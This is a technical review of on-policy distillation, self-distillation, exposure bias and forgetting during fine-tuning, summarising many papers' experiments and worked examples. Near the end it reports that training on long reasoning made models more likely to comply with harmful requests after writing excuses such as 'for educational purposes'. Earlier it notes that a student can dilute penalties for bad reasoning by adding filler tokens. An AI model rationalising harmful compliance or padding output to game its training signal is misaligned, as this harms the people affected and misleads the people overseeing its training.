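Suppose the student has written "Council approves plan to close library, which". The teacher gives "stays" a probability of 0.7 and "shuts" 0.3, while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Many implementations look only at the token the student actually sampled and compute its advantage:

$$A_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

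This is +1.25 for "stays" and −0.98 for "shuts", so training raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second. The average over the student's samples is 0.2 × 1.25 − 0.8 × 0.98, or about −0.53, which is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. Training can also use forward KL on the same prefixes, but this requires the teacher's distribution over the whole vocabulary or a token sampled from it.

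The best divergence depends on the task. In the T5 experiments, reverse KL was much better than forward KL for instruction tuning, while forward KL did well on mathematics. A bounded mixture of the two worked best on translation. Divergences closer to reverse KL made the output less varied, and their advantage on summarisation mostly disappeared when the student decoded greedily. Part of the gain therefore comes from a sharper distribution, as with MixCE.

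*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong et al., 2023) minimises the reverse KL divergence of whole outputs. Each token's score then includes the advantages of all later tokens, so training can penalise "approves" for the unlikely text it leads to. This makes the updates noisy, so the method computes the immediate term exactly. It averages the later terms because long outputs add up more negative terms, which pushed students towards empty answers. It samples each training token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student because small students produced repetitive phrases that the teacher scored highly.

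Gu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA student on its own outputs, with corrections from a 13-billion-parameter teacher. On one set of instructions, GPT-4's ratings of the student's answers were 76.4% of its ratings of the reference answers, compared with 73.7% for ordinary distillation and 79.0% for the teacher. On some other test sets, the student's answers overlapped with the references more than the teacher's did. Gu and colleagues suggest that the teacher has exposure bias because it was trained with teacher forcing, and that the student has less. However, all the models sampled at a temperature of 1, which favours a student with a sharper distribution and could be a simpler explanation for this result.

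### Self-distillation

A separate teacher is not always available. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as student and teacher. The student receives only the question, while the teacher also receives a reference answer as an example and an instruction to write its own response. The student generates a rollout, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's. If the summariser writes "Council has", the teacher can predict "rejected" because its prompt contains "Council rejects plan to close library". The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The derivation uses reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL worked best in practice.

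The method needs a model that can make good use of an example. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems by itself and 100% with the matching reference answer in its prompt. To check whether it had copied the answers, Shenfeld and colleagues inspected 50 of its written explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them.

They also expected less forgetting, because the teacher stays close to the original model. Its KL divergence from that model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT on the same references. These figures compare the student's training target with a model that has finished training, so they don't show how far the student itself moves. Training one model on three skills in sequence gave better evidence. With SFT, performance on each skill dropped once training on the next began, whereas self-distillation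 largely preserved it.

*iSDFT* (2026) describes full agreement with the teacher as one extreme, which puts the most weight on learning something new. It also allows intermediate targets that use only part of the information in the reference.

### Dual exposure biases

*LLMR* (2024) measures a distilled student's exposure bias by using the teacher as the expert on every prefix. It uses a version of the excess error that Arora and colleagues measured, and reports high values for distillation with either KL direction. The calculation assumes that the teacher's predictions remain good after a prefix that only the student would write.

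In May 2026, Wang, Yan and colleagues challenged that assumption in *Backtracking When It Strays*. They describe two exposure biases. The first arises when a student trained on the teacher's text has to continue from its own prefixes. The second, which they call reversed exposure bias, arises when the teacher has to score text that follows the student's prefixes. Their teachers were Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, and the student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had first been trained on the teacher's solutions.

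The teacher was confident on text it had written, and the student was much less confident on that text. The student consistently gave the tokens in its own text a higher probability than the teacher did, so most of the feedback lowered probabilities. Wang and colleagues also found that each model's next-token predictions in the two kinds of text grew further apart as the texts got longer.

These measurements do not show that the teacher's feedback is wrong. The average advantage on the student's samples is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can never be positive, even if the teacher is flawless. The teacher's and student's predictions would also diverge if they favored different correct solutions to the same problem. To show that a teacher is unreliable, one has to check the results its continuations reach.

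### How often teachers recover

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026) reports such a check. The student was Qwen3-1.7B after 80 steps of on-policy distillation, and the teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The researchers took 150 correct and 150 incorrect student solutions, cut each at eight points from the beginning to about seven eighths of its length, and had both models finish it 16 times from each cut.

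When the teacher continued correct solutions, it reached the right answer at least 93% of the time at every cut. Its success rate fell sharply on incorrect ones, even for the 85 problems it could solve by itself at least half the time, where it dropped from 82% with no prefix to 29% at the last cut. The share of continuations that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%, so the teacher was often following the student's mistake.

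Incorrect solutions supplied 61% of the training tokens, and 53% of those tokens followed prefixes from which the teacher reached a correct answer less than 20% of the time. The tokens after these prefixes made up about 32% of all training tokens (0.61 × 0.53). Some of these prefixes belong to problems that the teacher could hardly solve in the first place.

A teacher that usually fails can still do better than the student. At the last cut, the teacher succeeded 29% of the time and the student 10%, so imitating the teacher perfectly would nearly triple the student's success rate. Some of the teacher's individual tokens may also be useful even when its whole continuation fails.

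The teacher was better at finding mistakes than at recovering from them. When the researchers asked it to list the errors in a partial solution, 73% to 81% of the errors it listed were real, whether or not it could continue correctly. (They did not measure how many errors it missed.)

### Why a good teacher may not be enough

Jiang and colleagues identify another problem that would remain even with an ideal teacher. Suppose the student has made a mistake and the teacher gives "Wait", the start of a correction, a probability of 0.4. The student gives it 0.01 and puts the rest on continuing as before. Forward KL pushes up the student's score for "Wait" by 0.39, while reverse KL pushes it up by only about 0.04, because it weights each token by the student's own probability. But Jiang and colleagues warn that forward KL's stronger push towards tokens with such low probability under the student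 can destabilise training.

With either divergence, the teacher's corrections don't change the rollout. The next prefix still contains the student's original word, not "Wait", so the teacher may recommend "Wait" again at the next position and the one after that. The student learns to start a correction but gets no training on how to finish one. Jiang and colleagues therefore have the teacher revise the whole rollout before distillation. In their self-distillation experiment, Qwen3-8B solved 9 of 23 competition problems after this training that it had failed in all 16 attempts beforehand, nearly twice as many as with the best method that left the rollouts unchanged.

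### Backtracking and critiques

MOTAB, a method from Wang and colleagues, intervenes while the student generates its output. It scores each reasoning step by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the step's tokens. A step must score above a threshold, which is lower where the teacher's predictions are more uncertain.

Suppose the student's four steps score 0.60, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.25, and the threshold is 0.30 throughout. The fourth step falls below the threshold, but the largest drop came at the third, so the teacher writes a correct continuation from the end of the second. The training text contains all four of the student's steps, then a word such as "However", then the teacher's continuation. SFT on this text teaches the student to correct itself after a realistic mistake, while the teacher never has to continue from one.

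With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, MOTAB averaged 66.6 on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.8 for SFT on the teacher's solutions. The best alternative, which replaces unsuitable steps as soon as the student writes them, averaged 59.4. Without backtracking, MOTAB's single-attempt score on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 34.2 to 30.8, a difference of only 8 answers out of 240.

The advantage over on-policy distillation was much smaller. With a smaller teacher and student, MOTAB scored 33.8 on AIME 2024, 31.7 on AIME 2025 and 79.0 on MATH-500. A version of on-policy distillation limited to the most probable tokens scored 32.9, 30.4 and 79.2, and SFT scored 18.8, 21.3 and 69.0. Avoiding bad prefixes made little difference here, though MOTAB needs less memory and computation.

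*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* instead has the teacher look at the reference answer and list the errors in a failed solution. The student keeps its text up to the last error and uses the list to rewrite the rest. The teacher then scores the rewritten part with the list still in view, while the student learns to produce that part without the list. Three quarters of the way through the remaining text, the teacher's success rate was 67% on the rewritten solutions, compared with 14% on the originals. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 50.1 with ordinary on-policy distillation to 54.7. Showing only the reference answer, without the list, lowered accuracy by 5.9 points.

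### Lower loss with lower accuracy

If teachers follow the student's errors, distillation should work worst on problems the student gets wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. They selected 1,034 problems that the student solved at most 75% of the time and trained it on 904 of them. The student's divergence from the teacher fell throughout training, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 also fell. All eight configurations they counted ended up below the original student. If increases and decreases were equally likely and independent, the probability of all eight changing in the same direction would be 0.8%.

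That figure overstates the evidence. Two of the eight configurations were not on-policy distillation. One used reinforcement learning without a teacher, and the other imitated reference solutions. The five main configurations give a probability of 6.3%, and they share the same student and test. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Three repeats of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points, while repeated tests of the untrained student gave scores from 40.0% to 46.7%. The results do show that the loss can fall without the answers improving.

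In an easier setting, the same code raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's score from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 school mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues conclude that the method fails when wrong prefixes dominate, but this control also changed the student, the teacher and the difficulty, so it does not isolate the cause.

A model can also collapse into repetitive text while its loss falls. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, distilled Qwen3-4B into an untuned 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training converged smoothly, yet 99.4% of the student's answers reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. None of the teacher's answers were severely repetitive, but the teacher gave long, repetitive rollouts higher advantages than good ones. Excluding rollouts that reached the length limit reduced the problem and raised accuracy by 3.1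 points.

Averaging the feedback over tokens can make this worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* that a student can weaken the penalty for bad reasoning by adding filler. If 100 tokens of bad reasoning have an average advantage of −0.5, adding 900 neutral tokens raises the average to −0.05. In the paper's experiments, the most accurate of four teachers produced the worst student, which scored about 2% on AIME 2025. Relative to the student's own probabilities, that teacher had favoured wrong solutions over right ones.

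### Fresh rollouts compared with saved ones

On-policy distillation regularly samples new rollouts from the latest version of the student. If its main benefit is to train the student on the prefixes it will meet in use, new rollouts should work better than old ones. Zhao, Fu and colleagues tested this on 17 student-teacher pairs in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (October 2026). They sampled rollouts from the initial student and computed the teacher's probabilities once, then reused both throughout training. The saved rollouts gave better results than new ones for 14 pairs and came within 2.6 points for the other three.

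The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics competitions. Overlap is the average share of the student's 64 most probable next tokens that are also among the teacher's 64.

| Student and teacher | Overlap | Before | Fresh rollouts | Saved rollouts | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 9.0 | 26.2 | 39.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B | 62.5% | 18.3 | 44.9 | 57.4 | 62.1 |
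| Nemotron-Cascade-2 and its mathematics version | 89.3% | 67.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.4 |

The figure for fresh rollouts in the first row comes from another paper, but Zhao and colleagues ran both methods for the second row and found nearly as large a difference. Across the 17 pairs, the advantage of saved rollouts was greatest where the overlap was low, with a correlation of −0.73. Saved rollouts were also up to 11 times faster.

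Zhao and colleagues explain that a poorly matched student's fresh rollouts tend to grow longer and move away from anything the teacher would write, which makes the teacher's feedback worse. Saved rollouts are usually shorter and avoid this problem. However, comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of freshness, because reusing old rollouts also changes the objective as training proceeds. The usual update follows the gradient of reverse KL only when the tokens come from the current student.

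Exposure bias may still play a role in these results. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the saved student rollouts with the teacher's own solutions, accuracy was lower on both pairs they tested. Prefixes similar to the student's own therefore seem to help, even if they do not match the current student exactly. But training on a model's own text may also disturb its features less, which could explain the difference instead.

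Evidence about which tokens matter also makes exposure bias a less convincing explanation. In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), training on the first 30% of each rollout worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on the last 30% taught the student almost nothing. If errors accumulate, early prefixes should differ least from correct text, so most of the gain came from where exposure bias should be smallest. Zhao and colleagues found that covering the whole solution worked better, but their saved rollouts were shorter and probably easier for the teacher to judge.

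Another explanation, from Cui and colleagues, is that distillation raises the probability of good answers the student could already produce. With two other teachers, both trained by reinforcement learning, distillation raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's success rate on 84% to 91% of the competition problems it could already solve. They found no problem that only the distilled student could solve, after giving the original student up to 1,024 attempts at the problems in doubt. These results fit their explanation, but a student that had learned to recover from its errors would also succeed more often on problems it could already solve.

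A more direct test would have the student continue from the same wrong prefixes before and after distillation. The student that succeeded only 10% of the time when continuing from a late point in its wrong solutions had already had 80 steps of on-policy distillation. Without a measurement from before those steps, we can't tell whether they taught it to recover from its mistakes.

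## Making the training data more like the model's own output

On-policy distillation needs a teacher and usually fresh rollouts. A simpler idea is to keep ordinary SFT but replace the references with text the model could have generated itself. In principle, this eases both failures. The training prefixes would be more like those the model conditions on in use, which should reduce exposure bias. The data would also contain fewer tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so training should disturb its representations less.

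*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how contradictory tokens, which conflict with a model's confident predictions, could cause forgetting. SFT data contains many of them, whereas the tokens in a model's own rollouts are either ones it considers likely or ones it chose while uncertain. Suppose the library summariser gives "blocks" a probability of 0.95 after "Council" and the reference word, "rejects", only 0.02. Either word would do, but the errors that drive the update are close to the maximum, at +0.98 for "rejects" and −0.95 for "blocks". Leaving such tokens out of the loss almost eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. But some of them carry what the model most needs to learn, which is a reason to reword the data instead.

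### Forgetting and distance from the base model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either SFT or GRPO. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and on six general benchmarks. GRPO models improved on the new task and kept almost all their earlier abilities. SFT models that did better on the new task lost more of their earlier abilities.

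The researchers then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under any training method. The best was the KL divergence from the base model $p_0$ to the fine-tuned model $p_\theta$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

A small image network allowed the most thorough test of this. The network first learned to classify handwritten digits and items of clothing, and was then fine-tuned to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many different answer distributions were perfectly accurate. One version of SFT labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer.

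The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much accuracy the network lost on clothing, whichever method had trained it. Changes in the weights explained 34% to 58%, and changes in the hidden activations 52% to 55%. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

The researchers also computed labels that were always correct and as close as possible to the network's original predictions. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fixed data can therefore preserve earlier abilities well, at least in this small network, if it is close enough to what the model would have produced.

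Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways, since it uses the model's own samples and can also lower the probability of wrong answers. To separate these, the researchers compared four objectives on the chemistry task:

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled anew during training. SimPO trains a model to prefer a given correct answer to a given wrong one. 1–0 REINFORCE preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Where the answers came from therefore mattered more than whether training included wrong ones, though the comparison covered only one task and one small model.

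A short calculation suggests why fresh samples are gentle. If a model already answers every question correctly, 1–0 REINFORCE gives all its samples the same weight, and the average update is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)] = 0$$

Fixed references keep changing the model until it reproduces them, even if its own answers were already right.

Later evidence that KL predicts forgetting is weaker. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across their models and tasks. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained models on documents instead of questions and answers. The correlations were between 0.22 and 0.54 for news-style articles, but three of the four for biomedical texts were negative. Each of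 these correlations is based on only a handful of models.

There is also no theoretical guarantee that KL on the new task limits forgetting. *TMS* (2026) proves a bound for any score between 0 and 1:

$$|\text{change in average score}| \le \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{old tasks}}\Big[\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid x))}\Big]$$

This bound uses prompts from the old tasks. A model could answer chemistry questions almost as before but respond very differently when asked for a poem. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that a penalty computed on the current task prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old.

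### Fresh samples and saved samples

Chen and colleagues began by asking why reinforcement learning does not abandon old abilities more readily than SFT. One might expect it to, because it corresponds to minimising reverse KL, which tends to concentrate on one peak of a distribution.

This does happen if the model is a single bell curve. They started one over an "old" peak at about −3 and trained it to cover a "new" peak at 3.5. When its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9 (on a scale from 0 to 1), its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 with forward KL and by 0.70 with reverse KL.

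To represent a language model's many abilities, they then gave their model two bell curves. One lay near the old peak, and the other started at 0.5 and had to move to 3.5. For the same gain, forward KL now reduced the overlap with the old peak by 0.12, while reverse KL moved the second curve across and left the first almost unchanged. The forward-KL samples all come from the new peak, so shifting weight from the first curve to the second raises their likelihood.

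However, the comparison may favour reverse KL. The appendix gives the target as a mixture of both peaks, so the reverse-KL objective may have directly rewarded staying on the old peak, which reinforcement learning on a new task does not do. Reverse KL also began to forget when the second curve had farther to move.

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task and tested them on others. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points without lowering that average.

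They also tested how recent the samples need to be, using two Qwen models. Self-SFT used correct answers that the initial model had written before training, while Iterative-SFT collected new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch. Iterative-SFT was about as accurate as SFT on the larger model's answers, or more accurate, and caused little or no forgetting. Self-SFT caused severe forgetting. After training on MMLU, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tasks with Self-SFT, compared with 11.9 with SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.5 with GRPO.

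This result is a problem for the idea of rewriting the data once before training. *RL's Razor* includes a proof that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers gives the distribution closest to the model's own among those that contain only correct answers. Self-SFT should therefore have had almost ideal data. One possible explanation is that saved answers stop being on-policy after the first update, and training on a small fixed set of them pulls the model towards particular wordings. Another is that the learning rate, 0.0001, is high for full fine-tuning.

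### Projection sampling

Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, nevertheless rewrite the data once and get good results. Their method, projection sampling, is for tasks that the model rarely solves by itself, where generating many answers and discarding the wrong ones would take too long.

For each prompt, let $C$ be the set of outputs that are equivalent to the expert's, for instance because they reach the same final answer. If $p$ is the base model, the target distribution is

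$$p_C(y) = \frac{p(y)}{Z} \;\text{ for } y \in C, \qquad p_C(y) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y \in C} p(y)$$

For any distribution $\pi$ that produces only outputs in $C$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_C) - \ln Z$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$, so the divergence from the base model is smallest when $\pi = p_C$. Suppose only three summaries are accurate, the library summariser gives them probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and the third is the reference. The target $p_C$ then gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its divergence from the base model is −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats. Always using the reference would give a divergence of −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats.

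To sample from this target, Karan and colleagues use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that changes a text step by step:

1. Cut the current text $y$ at a random point.
2. Show the model the expert solution and have it continue from the cut in its own words, which gives a candidate $y'$.
3. Accept the candidate with probability

$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y')}{p(y)} \cdot \frac{\kappa(y \mid y')}{\kappa(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

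and otherwise keep the current text.

Here $\kappa(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ from $y$, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to a text without the expert solution in its prompt. If the candidate is twice as probable as the current text under $p$, but the model is three times as likely to propose it as to propose the reverse change, the acceptance probability is 2 × 1/3, or about 0.67. With enough steps, the samples follow the target distribution if the proposals stay in $C$ and can eventually reach all of it. The method builds each text in blocks and makes ten proposals per block, so the longest solutions require generating well over 100,000 tokens per training example.

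The acceptance step matters because a model that is given the solution may write text to which it would assign low probability without the solution. Rewriting alone did not reliably reduce forgetting when Padmanabhan and colleagues had models rephrase the training documents in their own words. Training on the original news-style articles lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 85.5 to 75.5, while training on its own rewrites lowered it to 49.9.

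In practice, Karan and colleagues accept a candidate whenever it is more probable under $p$ than the current text. This saves computation, but it also sharpens the data, because it favours the most probable texts instead of sampling from the target. The proof that no step moves the data farther from the base model does not cover this shortcut, although the measured divergence fell steadily over ten steps in the chemistry experiment.

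The proposals also don't always stay in $C$. About 94% of the resampled chemistry solutions had the right final answer, and even those can contain new mistakes. In one published example, the expert correctly treats oxane as a six-membered ring, while the resampled version calls it a five-membered ring and still arrives at the right molar weight.

### Results in chemistry, mathematics and medicine

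The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Earlier abilities" is the average of MMLU, the science test GPQA and three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Chemistry | Earlier abilities after chemistry | Medicine | Earlier abilities after medicine | MMLU after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 59.7 | 35.3 | 59.7 | 68.7 |
| SFT on expert solutions | 61.8 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 35.3 | 61.4 |
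| SFT on one-step rewrites | 61.3 | 55.8 | 45.7 | 51.2 | 57.1 |
| Self-distillation | 61.8 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 50.1 | 55.3 |
| SFT on resampled solutions | 66.0 | 58.6 | 45.8 | 51.6 | 52.3 |

On chemistry, resampling had the best results on both the new task and retention. (The untrained model's five scores average 60.3, so the loss after resampling was 1.7 points, not 1.1.) The test had 600 questions, so the lead of 4.2 points on the new task is only about 1.5 standard errors. Simple rewriting achieved more than half of the improvement in retention.

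The medical results are less favourable. Resampling preserved earlier abilities only 0.4 points better than simple rewriting, and it lowered MMLU by 16.4 points, compared with 7.3 for plain SFT. Plain SFT had a much lower average mainly because of its losses in mathematics. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 91.8 to 36.4, while resampling kept it at 83.3. Training on medical answers probably didn't erase arithmetic, so much of this drop may reflect a change in how the model writes its answers. The MMLU results contradict the idea that data closer to the model's own output always preserves more of its earlier abilities.

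Plain SFT on chemistry caused little forgetting in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, another chat model, lowering the average of its earlier abilities from 60.1 to 59.0. Resampling raised that average to 61.7, but self-distillation did slightly better on chemistry, at 59.7 compared with 58.3 for resampling.

Another test supports the idea that the training data should suit the particular model. When Karan and colleagues trained Qwen on solutions they had resampled for Olmo, it scored 57.3 on chemistry, lower than when trained on the original expert solutions. This makes it unlikely that resampling helps simply by producing explanations that are clearer for any model.

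Resampling had its largest effect in mathematics. Plain SFT on existing solutions lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on hard problems from 31.5% to 24.3%. Training on resampled solutions raised it to 49.5%, above GRPO's 45.7%. Earlier abilities hardly changed. But this experiment did not include one-step rewrites, so the benefit could come mostly from replacing terse solutions with fuller ones in the model's own style.

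### Can ordinary SFT avoid forgetting?

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that much of the forgetting blamed on off-policy data comes from badly chosen training settings. They reran the experiment in which SFT on MMLU had lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's performance on other tasks by 38.5 points. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO on MMLU and lost essentially nothing on the other tasks.

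They also trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. Lowering the learning rate and batch size reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 points, or one question out of 97, and preserved 9.27 more points of earlier ability. With a fixed number of passes through the data, smaller batches mean more updates, so a model can still learn the task at a low learning rate. When a model was trained on chemistry and then on tools, SFT with gentler settings in the second stage preserved both chemistry and general abilities about as well as self-distillation did. Self-distillation worked over a wider range of settings, but it also caused substantial forgetting when the researchers chose settings only for the new task.

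Chen and colleagues also tried a lower learning rate, with up to ten epochs of Self-SFT. This reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task. *RL's Razor* is harder to dismiss because it varied the settings of both methods, but its lowest learning rate for SFT was 0.00001, so it may have missed gentler settings.

Low rates can make it harder for the model to learn new facts. In one of Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments with news-style articles, a lower rate reduced the drop in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score from 14.9 points to 4.0 and the drop in its mathematics score from 25.4 to 4.6. But it also lowered the model's score on questions about the articles from 40.9 to 36.3.

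Forgetting is still common in practice. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuned models lost an average of 33.2 points in general abilities relative to the models they came from. This is compatible with the work of Joshi and colleagues, who show only that SFT can avoid severe forgetting. Their results make it hard to claim that on-policy data is necessary, but such data may still be useful because it makes the result less sensitive to the training settings.

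### Can ordinary SFT generalise?

Researchers also disagree about how well SFT transfers to new tasks, as opposed to how well it preserves old abilities. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one epoch, Qwen3-14B-Base was better at mathematics but worse at following instructions, as earlier studies had reported. Over eight epochs of training, scores in code, science and instruction following typically fell at first, then rose above their starting level.

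Repeating the same examples helped. With 640 updates in each case, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. But more aggressive training, with the learning rate doubled to 0.0001 and kept constant over 16 epochs, lowered scores broadly, including in mathematics.

In Ren and colleagues' experiments, unlike Joshi and colleagues', a lower learning rate made the results after one epoch worse. The two findings are compatible because Ren and colleagues started from base models that had not yet learned to behave as assistants, and so had fewer post-training skills to lose. Long reasoning also takes more training to learn.

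The data also mattered a great deal. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base after eight epochs:

| Training data | MATH-500 | Code | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning from Qwen3-32B | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
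| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Ren and colleagues attribute the poor results of training on human-written solutions to the quality of those solutions, since many skip steps. But text from Qwen3-32B is probably also closer to what another Qwen3 model would write, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of quality from that of similarity to the model. Similarity is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model from a different developer, worked about as well.

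The same data barely helped a 1.7-billion-parameter model and sometimes made it worse. Training on long reasoning also made the larger models more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after they had generated justifications such as "for educational purposes".

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trace some failures to training prompts that never vary. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, always with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". It solved 98% of the familiar puzzles but none when the prompt renamed the commands, for example as the numbers 1 to 4. The model could still solve the puzzles, because it solved 93% when the researchers kept the new prompt but accepted the old commands.

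They then gave the four commands random words as names in every training example. Accuracy with unfamiliar names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%. This improvement came from making the model use the instructions, not from making the answers resemble its own output, since the targets were still moves from a search program.

Varied prompts did not help with harder puzzles. On larger grids with two boxes, the model solved 19% with fixed prompts and 9% with varied ones. Adding written reasoning to the varied prompts raised the 9% to 40%, compared with 10% for a model trained by reinforcement learning after a short SFT stage. However, the reasoning came from a model that had been trained by reinforcement learning on the task, and Lin and colleagues chose the best checkpoints by their test scores. They also studied only two tasks and did not test whether the models kept their earlier abilities.

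### Effects on representations and exposure bias

Fine-tuning can erase a property such as sarcasm from the hidden vectors without changing any output, so a small KL divergence between outputs doesn't show that the vectors have kept their information. In *RL's Razor*, the similarity of the hidden vectors to those of the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. Like the latent shift that Huan and colleagues reported, this similarity measures how much the vectors changed, not whether the change did any damage.

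Retention scores are ambiguous too. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly damaged instruction following, mathematics and code, the skills that post-training had improved most. Scores hardly changed on tests where post-training had made little difference. Much of the forgetting in chat models may therefore be a return to pre-trained behaviour, with the pre-trained features largely intact.

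The evidence on exposure bias is even more limited. A model can keep its MMLU score, which depends on choosing the right letter, and still do badly after making a mistake in its own text.

The benefit may also be only partial, because resampled solutions resemble the model's own text in style, but the method is meant to keep only those that end correctly. If a model answers one question in three correctly, the target distribution excludes two thirds of its outputs, including most of the prefixes that lead to wrong answers. The summariser's training data would include "Council approves" only if the rest of the summary corrected the mistake. Long reasoning may help more, because a solution that contains an error and its correction can stay in the data if the final answer is right.

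No published study appears to measure both failures in the same training runs. *RL's Razor* comes closest because it includes retention scores and hidden vectors for the same kinds of models, but it does not test for exposure bias. The claim that more model-like data eases both failures therefore rests partly on direct evidence about forgetting and partly on an untested expectation about how models handle their own mistakes.
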